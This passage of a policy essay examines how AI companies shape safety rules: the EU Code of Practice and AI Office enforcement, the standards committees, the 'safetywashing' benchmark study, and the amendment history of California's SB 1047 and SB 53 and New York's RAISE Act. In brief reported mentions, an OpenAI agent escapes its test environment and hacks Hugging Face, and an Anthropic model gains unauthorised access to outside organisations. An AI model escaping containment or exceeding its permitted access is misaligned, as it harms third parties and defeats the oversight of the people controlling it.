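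xAI's choice suggests that the safety chapter was not the hardest part to accept, at least for one company. A developer that already had a framework would have had to do fairly little to comply with that chapter's central requirement, whereas the copyright chapter affected how companies collect their training data. But the safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, so for many smaller signatories it costs nothing.

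Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but it affects them even if they refuse. For signatories, the European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the code, and promises them less paperwork and more predictability. A company that doesn't sign must show some other way of meeting its legal duties, and GovAI notes that the Commission draws on the code when judging the alternative. Meta, which refused to sign, may therefore have to explain why its methods are as good as the code's. Even a voluntary standard shapes demand for safety measures, because officials judge other approaches against it.

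The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can investigate developers, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Days before these powers took effect, OpenAI publicly explained how its existing safety and security work aligned with the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

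The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They covered security, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests showed the office expected companies to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way.

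In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the EU AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, explains that the requests followed two incidents during the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already disclosed documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient.

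This is evidence that officials won't accept just any documents companies are used to producing. Virkkunen said the questions concerned security, how companies monitor the use of their models, and outside evaluation, which is one of the requirements the experts kept despite industry objections. But two hacking incidents prompted the requests, and without them the AI Office might have accepted the same documents.

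Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act applies to models that companies put on the European market, so whether it covers a model still being tested may be open to argument. On 4 December the Cypriot news agency relayed a Bloomberg report that Anthropic and OpenAI were both expected to face EU investigations (ΚΥΠΕ, 2026, *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI*). Neither company is known to have paid a fine under the code or the rules behind it.

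The AI Office also has few people to check what companies write. Soares reports that it had 145 staff in July 2026, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed hiring 38 more. A report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. An office with too few engineers can confirm that a framework covers the right headings, but it will struggle to tell whether the tests are any good.

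### The committees behind the AI Act's technical standards

The code covers general-purpose models. For "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards. Their joint AI committee is called JTC 21. A company that follows the finished standards will be legally presumed to comply with the Act, so most companies will probably use them rather than argue for their own interpretation.

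In *Bias Baked In* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory found that 55% of the 143 JTC 21 members it counted came from companies or consultancies, while fewer than one in ten represented civil society. These figures describe the committee's membership but don't show whose wording was adopted. Some company members also compete with one another, and a small European software firm may want different rules from Microsoft.

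National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR, vote on CEN and CENELEC standards, and larger countries' votes count for more in the final ballot. Companies have no direct vote, which limits the formal power of any one company, but a multinational can send employees to several countries' national committees at once. At ETSI, a third European standards organisation, companies vote directly, and those with higher turnover pay higher fees and get more votes. However, the Commission did not ask ETSI to write the AI Act's standards.

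Large firms benefit more from the time and money that standards work requires than from the voting rules. Committee work is unpaid and can take years, and whoever drafts a clause has an advantage over those who comment on it. In an invented example, if sending one expert cost €50,000 a year in salary and travel, a company with revenue of €50 billion would spend a millionth of that revenue, while a charity with a budget of €500,000 would spend a tenth of its budget. The EU pays for a few organisations to take part on behalf of consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment, but they have no vote.

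The committee's slow progress has already changed the law. It missed its original April 2025 deadline, and that November the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. As Lawfare describes it, the length of the proposed delay depended partly on when the standards were ready. The amended Act instead postpones most of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The rules for general-purpose models were not delayed.

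Delay benefits companies that would rather not comply, even if they never get the text changed. That doesn't mean anyone stalled on purpose. The committee had to reach consensus on a new subject, and companies trying to prepare for the law also needed the standards. But committee members have a reason not to hurry when the timetable depends on their progress, and fixed dates remove that reason.

### When a safety test measures something else

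Yew and Judge criticize company-led standards more broadly. They argue that companies use safety and privacy technologies partly to influence the law. Some technologies help companies avoid existing rules, while others help change future rules by directing officials toward voluntary standards. As an example of the first, Google told the Commission in 2021 that certain privacy techniques would make it difficult to give regulators direct access to datasets, so a feature that protects users also became an argument against inspection.

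Yew and Judge's main example of the second kind is the testing of models for dangerous abilities. Companies call these tests rigorous when explaining why their frameworks can be trusted, but call the science of testing "nascent" when commenting on proposed laws. OpenAI called it nascent in 2023 while urging governments to help it mature, and Amodei did the same in 2024 when arguing against legislating "too prescriptively, too early". Companies also fund research to improve the tests, partly through a fund that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI support. Yew and Judge say this research then makes the voluntary frameworks look more credible.

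The two descriptions don't strictly contradict each other, because a test can be useful before anyone knows how to write a good law about it. But if the tests are too immature for a law, they are also a weak basis for a company's decision to release a model. People outside the industry also consider testing immature. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which informed SB 53, says that AI lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. It draws a different conclusion, that governments should make policies that generate better evidence, such as disclosure rules and protection for outside testers.

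Yew and Judge study what companies said and how their technologies could affect regulation. They don't show that an official dropped a rule because of a company's tests, and they say the technologies may still protect people. Their open-source example doesn't show that a company's request changed the law, either. Google asked in 2021 for the AI Act to exempt open-source software, and the final Act largely did, but academics and small developers had their own reasons to want that exemption.

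There is firmer evidence that some safety tests measure the wrong thing. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether models score better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. The paper gave each of 26 chat models a general ability score, based on 12 benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results on those benchmarks. The paper then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by general ability.

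| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Methods for supervising very capable AI work | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | The model avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | The model's answers match what people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | The model treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
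| Human Jailbreaks | The model resists tricks to make it misbehave | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | The model doesn't just agree with the user | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | The model lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

A correlation of 100% would mean that the safety benchmark ranked the models exactly as general ability did, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to be less safe. The ordinary ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first four safety benchmarks in the table measured general ability at least as well as tests designed for that purpose. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks had this problem. It lets a company present an ordinary improvement in its product as progress on safety, which the researchers called safetywashing.

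If a law required a minimum score on TruthfulQA, developers could comply by building more capable models, which they already do for profit. This would be an almost perfect case of steering, because compliance would cost them nothing extra. The benchmark still has value, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users. But because scores correlate highly with capability, a rule based on the benchmark would add little to what the market already rewards.

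Most tests in safety frameworks instead measure whether a model can help build a weapon or hack a computer. More capable models do worse on such tests, as the last row of the table shows, so a developer can't pass them just by making its model more capable. Safetywashing is therefore a stronger objection to using truthfulness or ethics scores as proof of safety than to the tests in the EU code. The models in the study are also more than two years old, and newer benchmarks may give different results.

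### The case for letting companies write standards

Speed is the main argument for private standards. Anthropic published its framework almost three years before the Commission could enforce a rule based on the same idea. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) argued that AI advances much faster than public regulators work, and that regulators lack the money to catch up. It proposed that governments set the goals and license private regulators, which would compete to supervise companies. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic.

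*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* develops a similar idea. In it, policy analyst Dean Ball notes that legal thresholds based on the computing power used in training failed to cover a new generation of "reasoning" models, even though these were plainly among the most advanced. He would let the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary and would protect developers from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. These bodies could also let rivals share safety information that they might otherwise withhold for fear of breaking competition law.

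This bargain is weak because a company will join only if certification costs less than the lawsuits it avoids. Suppose a developer expects misuse lawsuits to cost it $20 million a year. It would accept a standard costing $15 million but reject one costing $30 million, even if the stricter standard prevented $100 million in harm to other people. The private standard can therefore be stricter where the courts would be stricter without it. Where victims can rarely win a lawsuit, companies will accept only a cheap standard.

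Competition between certifiers can also lower standards. Yew and Judge compare AI evaluators with the credit rating agencies that gave good ratings to the banks paying them. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against certifiers competing to be lenient, and government could withdraw a lax certifier's authority. *Both eyes open* (2023), a mathematical model of Clark and Hadfield's proposal, shows that how government pays certifiers also matters. If they earn money only by catching unsafe companies, good certifiers may not enter the market, because companies learn to behave just well enough to avoid detection. In the model, it works better to pay certifiers regularly and withhold the money when they miss something they should have found.

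### What happened in the chemical industry

The chemical industry has written its own safety standards for long enough that researchers can measure the results. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical companies created a programme called Responsible Care. The American industry association adopted it in 1988 and required its members to take part. Members promised to follow codes on issues such as pollution and plant safety, but for many years the programme did not require outside checks on whether they did.

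*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, reduced their pollution more slowly than comparable non-members. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) compared plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that participation raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Both studies had to allow for the possibility that dirtier companies were more likely to join, which is difficult to rule out completely.

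But the programme seems to have worked well against accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, estimated that it reduced the likelihood of accidents by about 69%. A plausible reason for the difference is that companies followed the standard more closely on accidents, because an explosion destroys their own plant and kills their own workers, while most of the damage from pollution falls on people living nearby.

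If AI developers behave similarly, their own standards should be most effective against theft of their models or a model's embarrassing escape from a test, and least effective against harm to strangers that nobody can trace to a particular model. The comparison is imperfect because an AI catastrophe could ruin the developer as well as its victims. But the risk of a very rare disaster may still have little influence on a company that needs to release its next model within months.

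### How to limit the authors' advantage

The chemical industry eventually made its members hire outside auditors. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties. Drawing on the history of consumer products and energy, Bommasani and colleagues recommend using industry expertise but verifying companies' claims independently. If outsiders verify the results, it matters less that a company wrote the test, because a test that misses obvious dangers will soon look inadequate. But the verifier has to be free to run other tests, because an auditor who is only allowed to check whether a company followed its own framework can't show that the framework is too weak.

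It also helps if the people who decide on the final text are not bound by it. The EU used independent experts for its code, and their additions are the best evidence that this made a difference. Signatories still have a role in how officials apply the code, as members of a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to do so consistently (European Commission). The forum that advises on the whole AI Act has a more balanced structure. In November 2026 its members elected one co-chair to represent commercial views and another to represent non-commercial views (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). A scientific panel of 60 independent experts also supports the AI Office, and can question technical claims that lawyers and campaigners could not easily assess.

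Governments could reduce the cost advantage of large firms by paying more public-interest experts to sit on committees and giving them a vote. They could also publish each draft of a standard and name whoever proposed each change. A request to delete a risk from a list rarely contains trade secrets, though companies might object that publication would expose them. Researchers could use this record to check whether the drafters accepted developers' requests more often than anyone else's, and whether the accepted changes made compliance cheaper.

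## When bills were debated, which safety measures survived?

Changes to California's bills are better documented than changes to European standards, because legislative committees publish analyses of successive versions and companies put their requests in letters. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 in 2025. New York's RAISE Act is a third case, but it is less well documented. The laws that passed mostly require things leading developers already did in some form, and California's legislators dropped outside audits and liability in the process. The later edits closely match the requests in one developer's letter. But there are few cases, and some decisions went against what the companies wanted.

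### What SB 1047 first required

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) describes the bill as it stood on 20 March 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or likely to perform as well as those. Before training one, a developer would have had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, and certify its answer under penalty of perjury. If the developer couldn't rule them out, it would have had to secure the model against theft, build in a way to shut the model down and write a safety protocol. It would then have had to test the trained model and hold back the release if an unreasonable risk remained.

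A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have received the certificates, issued guidance and accredited auditors. Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents. The attorney general could have sought damages for victims and fines of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones.

In June an Assembly committee added a requirement that, from 2028, developers get a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a model. This came close to licensing, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) states that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime". The committee also said that the required risk assessments broadly matched procedures developers already claimed to follow. Senator Wiener similarly described the bill as a way to codify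 commitments that large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. So even the strict bill drew on company practice, and the dispute was mostly over who would check the companies' work and what would happen if it was poor.

### Where the developers stood

The Future of Life Institute has collected the companies' positions on SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, with links to letters and news reports. The table combines these positions with the companies' later statements.

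| Developer | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July letter: support if amended. August letter: benefits probably outweigh costs | Endorsed it in a letter and a public statement | Its policy chief criticised it; the company now supports it |
| OpenAI | Opposed it in an August letter | Opposed it | Now supports it |
| Google | Opposed it in a letter to Wiener | Its trade association opposed it unless amended | Its trade associations opposed it |
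| Meta | Raised concerns in a June letter | Its trade association opposed it unless amended; Meta was milder once it had passed | Its trade associations opposed it |
| xAI | Elon Musk supported it in a post on X | No known position | No known position |

Musk wrote that California should "probably" pass SB 1047, although the bill would have covered his own company. According to the institute's summary, Meta objected to licensing, among other things, though no version of the bill contained it.

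### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic (2024) sent the most detailed request, a seven-page letter dated 23 July 2024. It wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core", that companies should have a safety plan, be honest about it and have a reason to make it work, but it thought the state should not "prescribe or enforce" the plan's contents. It described its own plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a reasonable burden for any company able to train such a model. This is unusually direct evidence that a company could bear the burden of a measure when it took its position.

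| Anthropic's request | SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | SB 53 as signed, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety plans instead of filing them with a new agency | Published with redactions, but the attorney general could see the rest | Yes |
| Let companies decide what the plans contain | Partly | Yes |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, but a new board would have issued rules and audit standards | Yes, with no board |
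| Allow 15 days to report incidents | No, 72 hours | Yes |
| Drop the duty on cloud companies to vet customers | No | Yes |
| Count a poor plan against a company in court after a catastrophe | Yes | No |

Within weeks of the letter, legislators abolished the Frontier Model Division and narrowed the state's power to act before any harm occurred. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), some of the division's powers moved to another agency, which could set binding requirements for private auditors. In August, Anthropic (2024) listed this among its remaining concerns.

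The division's removal comes closer to meeting the test for steering than anything else in the record. A company requested it in writing, the edit followed quickly, and the result left companies freer to carry on as before. Causation is uncertain, though, because other companies also disliked the division and legislators may have been responding to all of them. The edits also may not reflect a change in what legislators wanted, since Wiener may have accepted a weaker bill only to get it passed.

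SB 53 resembles Anthropic's 2024 proposal more closely, but the resemblance is harder to interpret because the bill came more than a year later, after an expert report. Anthropic had proposed that the state stop supervising companies in advance and instead hold them responsible afterwards. If a company's plan fell short of best practice in a way that contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability, even if somebody else had misused the model. SB 53 leaves out the advance supervision, as Anthropic proposed, but it also leaves out the liability.

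### SB 53 got stronger, then weaker

In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection strengthened SB 53. It added yearly outside audits but delayed them until 2030, which would give the new auditing industry time to grow. It also added a requirement that developers say whether they could shut down a model in an emergency, though it did not require them to have that ability.

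The amended text of 5 September no longer included the audits, and the final list of what a framework must cover does not mention shutdown. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists several less noticed cuts. Contractors, including outside testers and auditors, lost their whistleblower protection. Companies would send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of models used only in-house, instead of publishing those assessments. Anthropic (2025) announced its endorsement of the bill on 8 September, three days after the date of the amended text.

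The July text also required a report if a developer lost control of a model and this caused death, injury or "damage to rights in money or property", but the September text left out damage to property. Within a year, in July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, which did not trigger the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Under the earlier wording, OpenAI would arguably have had to report the hack. OpenAI disclosed it anyway, and in August 2026 asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing, but only for conduct that could break through another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

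Industry groups won only some of the changes they wanted to SB 53. In its last letter on the bill, a group of trade associations asked for 60 days to correct violations before any penalty, called quarterly reports on in-house models unnecessary, and objected that a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error. The final law kept the fine and did not include the 60-day correction period. Quarterly reports remained the default, although a company can propose another reasonable schedule.

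### What New York kept

In September 2025 the California committee compared SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act, which was then waiting for Governor Hochul's decision. The RAISE Act allowed 72 hours to report an incident and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The version New York's legislature passed also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 had.

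The amended act has no such ban. According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), its maximum fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, 90% lower than before the amendment. It defines a catastrophe in nearly the same way as California's law, and it requires a report on loss of control only after death or injury. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. California exempts them too.

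But New York's law includes two requirements that no company was meeting by choice. It kept the 72-hour deadline, which Anthropic had said in 2024 was more likely to distract people responding to an incident than to help them. It also requires large developers to register with a new state office by 1 January 2027, and the attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)).

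The companies' reported change of position also doesn't fit a simple account of companies steering legislation. 張 (2026) reports in *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lobbied against the bill for a year, then declared their support a month after Hochul signed it. They may have liked the amended version or seen nothing to gain from opposing an existing law. At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, representatives of the same four companies would not promise to hold back a model that had not passed independent safety tests.

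### Counting the survivors

The first column below uses the March 2024 version of SB 1047, because it came first and the later bills borrowed from it.

| Measure | In the first draft? | Already done voluntarily by a leading developer? | Who opposed it? | In the final laws? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | A written plan, filed with the state | Yes | Trade groups objected to the detail required | Yes, in both states |
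| Incident reports | Yes, within 72 hours | In part | OpenAI; Anthropic opposed the deadline | Yes: 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for employees | In part, by Anthropic's account | Trade groups; Anthropic wanted it narrower | Yes in California, for staff who handle serious risks |
| Outside audit | Only "as appropriate"; compulsory in later versions | No, though a few companies had promised reviews | OpenAI; Anthropic objected to the state's power over auditors | No |
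| Shutdown ability | Yes | Largely, for models on a company's own servers | Open-source developers feared a built-in kill switch | No |
| Liability for harm | Yes | No | Meta, among others | No |
| Licensing | No | No | Meta, though no draft contained it | No |
| Penalties | 10%, then 30% of development cost | No | Trade groups; Anthropic, where no harm had occurred | Yes, but far smaller |

Developers already carried out four of these measures at least in part: frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection and shutdown. Three of those four survived. Of the three other measures that legislators considered, only penalties survived. Licensing neither survived nor failed, because no draft included it. Developers may have succeeded in keeping it off the agenda, or Wiener may simply have left it out because he didn't think he could pass it.

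The pattern is weak evidence of steering. If chance alone had picked four survivors from the seven measures, at least three would have come from the first group 37% of the time. If penalties count as a loss because they shrank so much, the figure falls to 11%. The bills may also reflect only one or two separate decisions, since Wiener wrote two of them and New York's amended law borrowed heavily from the second.

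Legislators kept frameworks in the form companies already used, a document whose contents the company chooses. Both states kept incident reports, but mostly for events that no company had yet experienced. Legislators settled on the version of each measure that least changed how developers work, with New York's deadline as the main exception.

### Would the same measures have survived anyway?

Cheap measures tend to survive in any legislature because few people fight them. This explains much of what survived, but not everything. A requirement that companies say whether they could shut a model down did not survive, though they could have met it with one sentence. Legislators also removed audits that would have begun in 2030 and so cost nothing for more than four years. An audit requirement might worry a company for reasons besides its price, since an auditor can find problems.

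When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not consider whether a model was used in a risky setting. SB 53 does not resolve either objection. It still applies only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Newsom also complained that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis, which led to the expert working group. SB 53 follows that group's emphasis on transparency.

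The experts' advice explains SB 53's contents better than its omissions. They favoured independent evaluation, and the committee cited this when it added audits to the bill. They also warned against using company size to decide which developers the law covers, because a small developer can build a dangerous model. Legislators nevertheless dropped the audits and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The higher threshold helped smaller developers but not OpenAI or Google, whose revenues were well above it. The trade associations also complained about the change, so large companies were not simply getting their way.

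People with no stake in a developer can also prefer light rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Legislators could have reached the same view without help from Anthropic.

Some companies opposed even the light version. OpenAI already had a safety framework when it opposed SB 53, so the bill's central duty would have required little extra work. A company trying to steer legislators toward what it already supplied should have welcomed the bill. OpenAI's behaviour in 2025 looks more like ordinary resistance to state regulation, while Anthropic's fits the steering explanation better. That August, OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements in place of the state's own rules.

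### Brussels: an exemption refused

During negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, companies asked for an exemption rather than a lighter duty. The European Commission's 2021 proposal concentrated on risky uses of AI and said very little about general-purpose models. As negotiators considered adding them, Google's lab DeepMind lobbied against classing them as "high-risk", according to the Future of Life Institute. Google argued that the duties should fall on the companies that adapt the models for particular uses. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2023 about models like GPT-4. Meta wanted an exemption for open-source models.

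Late in 2023 the French and German governments also resisted binding rules for general-purpose AI models, after lobbying by the European developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha, but the EU's final AI Act included such rules. The Act doesn't class these models as high-risk, which is part of what Google and OpenAI wanted, but it does impose separate duties on their developers. The strictest duties apply by default to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Open-source developers got a partial exemption that doesn't cover the most powerful models.

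The companies failed partly because AI became a prominent public issue while they were lobbying. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, in the middle of the negotiations, and lawmakers would have had trouble explaining to voters why a law on AI left it out. This fits the finding in *American Business and Political Power* that companies do worse when the public pays attention. Most of the practical detail then moved to the Code of Practice, where developers had more to offer the drafters.

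### Child safety: audits and liability survive

California's rules on chatbots for children are a useful comparison, because the same legislature and governor dealt with many of the same companies. OpenAI and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media had each proposed a ballot measure, and in January 2026 they agreed on a joint one. The legislature passed the rules as Senate Bill 1119, which Newsom signed that September. Its supporters call it Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly coached him.

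*California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI negotiated with the bill's authors, at times tensely, and that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon also took part. Sam Altman also tried to reach Newsom shortly before the vote, according to *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* (Novak, 2026). OpenAI already offered some of the required features, such as parental controls. Anthropic negotiated an exemption on the grounds that it doesn't allow users under 18.

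Yet the law also requires independent audits and makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against harmful conversations. A year earlier, California's legislators had refused to impose either requirement for catastrophic risks. OpenAI said it was happy to support the law.

Audits and liability could pass in Sacramento, even with the largest developers involved. The main difference from SB 53 was probably demand. Voters could picture the harm and name a victim, which they cannot yet do for the catastrophes in SB 53, and few legislators would want to defend a chatbot company against the parents of a dead teenager. The comparison is imperfect because a year had also passed and the industry had become less popular.

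### Why ask for one national rule?

Companies that lose a fight over a state law can ask Congress to override it. In 2025 House Republicans passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. OpenAI, Google and Meta supported federal preemption that year, while Anthropic opposed the moratorium. In a carefully worded statement, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, wrote that the proposal showed how seriously Congress took the issue, and that OpenAI supported "the goal of a strong, national approach".

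In December 2025, after another attempt in Congress failed, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal funds. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has contested each of these moves (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). Six months later, states were increasingly passing AI laws despite the order (ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026)), and Illinois has since joined California and New York in passing a law on the most advanced models.

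Differences between state laws on the safety of advanced models were not yet much of a problem in 2026, although the usual argument for a national rule is that 50 different laws would be expensive to follow. California and New York use the same computing and revenue thresholds and almost the same definition of catastrophe. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours will normally meet both states' deadlines. The cost of conflicting rules is more serious for AI in hiring, health care or insurance, where state laws differ more.

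A better explanation concerns the laws that states might pass next. A developer that sells one model across the country has to build it for the strictest state. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the 50 states has a 5% chance of passing a really demanding law, and that their decisions are independent. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

If only Congress could pass such a law, and its chance were also 5%, the company would face a 5% risk instead. The true gap is smaller because states copy one another, but a company may still prefer a single national decision even if Congress is no friendlier than the average state. It would also have to lobby only once, in a legislature that often fails to act.

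Congress had not settled whether to override state AI laws by early December 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had proposed overriding state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Lawmakers, industry representatives and privacy advocates were still arguing over preemption on 2 December (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and Smith (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026) expects state laws to remain but thinks a federal standard is possible.

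The content of that standard would help show what each company wants. A company that worries only about conflicting rules should accept a national law as strict as the strictest state's, including New York's 72-hour deadline and registration requirement, while a company that wants lighter rules would insist on a weaker one. The moratorium proposed in 2025 would have blocked state laws without creating any federal safety duties, so a wish for consistency alone can't easily explain support for it. That wish is a much better explanation for OpenAI's 2026 request for mandatory testing and outside assessment.

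## Why do some developers ask to be regulated?

Most companies resist new rules, but some AI developers have asked governments to impose them. They may sincerely fear that careful developers will lose out to less careful competitors. They may also want to burden their rivals, head off stricter rules or advertise how powerful their models are. Anthropic has taken more positions against its own interests than other developers have, but the bill it privately offered Congress in 2026 was weaker than what it had called for in public. OpenAI proposed licensing in 2023, opposed milder laws in 2024 and 2025, and supported compulsory rules again in 2026.

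### Four explanations

A developer that worries about safety may ask for regulation because being careful alone would put it at a disadvantage. Suppose two developers each choose to be careful or to rush. In this invented example, each earns 8 if both are careful and 5 if both rush. If only one rushes, it earns 10 and the careful one earns 2. Each earns more by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and earn 5. A law that made both careful would give each of them 8. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies described this problem in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to help develop tools for slowing all of them down.

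A less flattering motive is to raise rivals' costs. A compliance cost of $20 million a year is 0.04% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, but 4% for one with $500 million. The larger company may gain more from weaker competition than it loses by complying.

A company may also back a mild law to prevent a harsh one. If it sees a 60% chance of a law that would cost it $100 million, its expected cost is $60 million. A milder law that cost it $30 million and ended the debate would halve that.

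Finally, a warning can work as advertising, because a model that could help hackers bring down a bank sounds very capable. When Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos models in 2026, Masnick, who writes the technology blog Techdirt, said the decision was either the greatest marketing hype ever or appropriate caution, and more likely something in between.

| Explanation | What a developer should do if it is true | What would count against it |
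|---|---|---|
| Sincere concern | Accept strict rules that bind everyone, and some costs alone | It opposes strict rules even when they cover all its rivals |
| Raising rivals' costs | Back rules that it can meet more cheaply than others can | It backs rules that hit itself hardest |
| Heading off stricter rules | Back mild bills once harsher ones look likely | It asks for strict rules when nobody threatens any |
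| Advertising | Warn loudly but avoid specific duties | It supports duties that delay or block its own products |

### Stigler and the bootleggers

In his 1971 *Theory of Economic Regulation*, which *Law Proofing the Future* quotes, the economist George Stigler concluded that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit." He treated regulation as something that politicians supply and industries buy with votes and money. An industry might want a subsidy, or rules such as licensing that keep newcomers out. Consumers pay for this in higher prices, but each loses too little to organise against it.

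Stigler's theory doesn't explain why the public would tolerate such rules. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked for American regulators, suggested an answer in his 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Some American states banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans for moral reasons, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited because the bans closed their legal competitors one day a week. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the bans, so the bootleggers never had to argue for them in public.

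The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI in a June 2023 essay. He cast people who sincerely feared AI as the Baptists, and chief executives who wanted protection from start-ups and open-source software as the bootleggers. An AI company could be both, since its staff may fear a catastrophe and its shareholders would welcome a barrier to competition.

In Yandle's story, bootleggers profit from a law that closes liquor shops on Sundays, but a law that actually stopped people drinking would ruin them. Similarly, the version of a safety law that a developer supports is better evidence of its motives than the reasons it gives.

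### A test of costly positions

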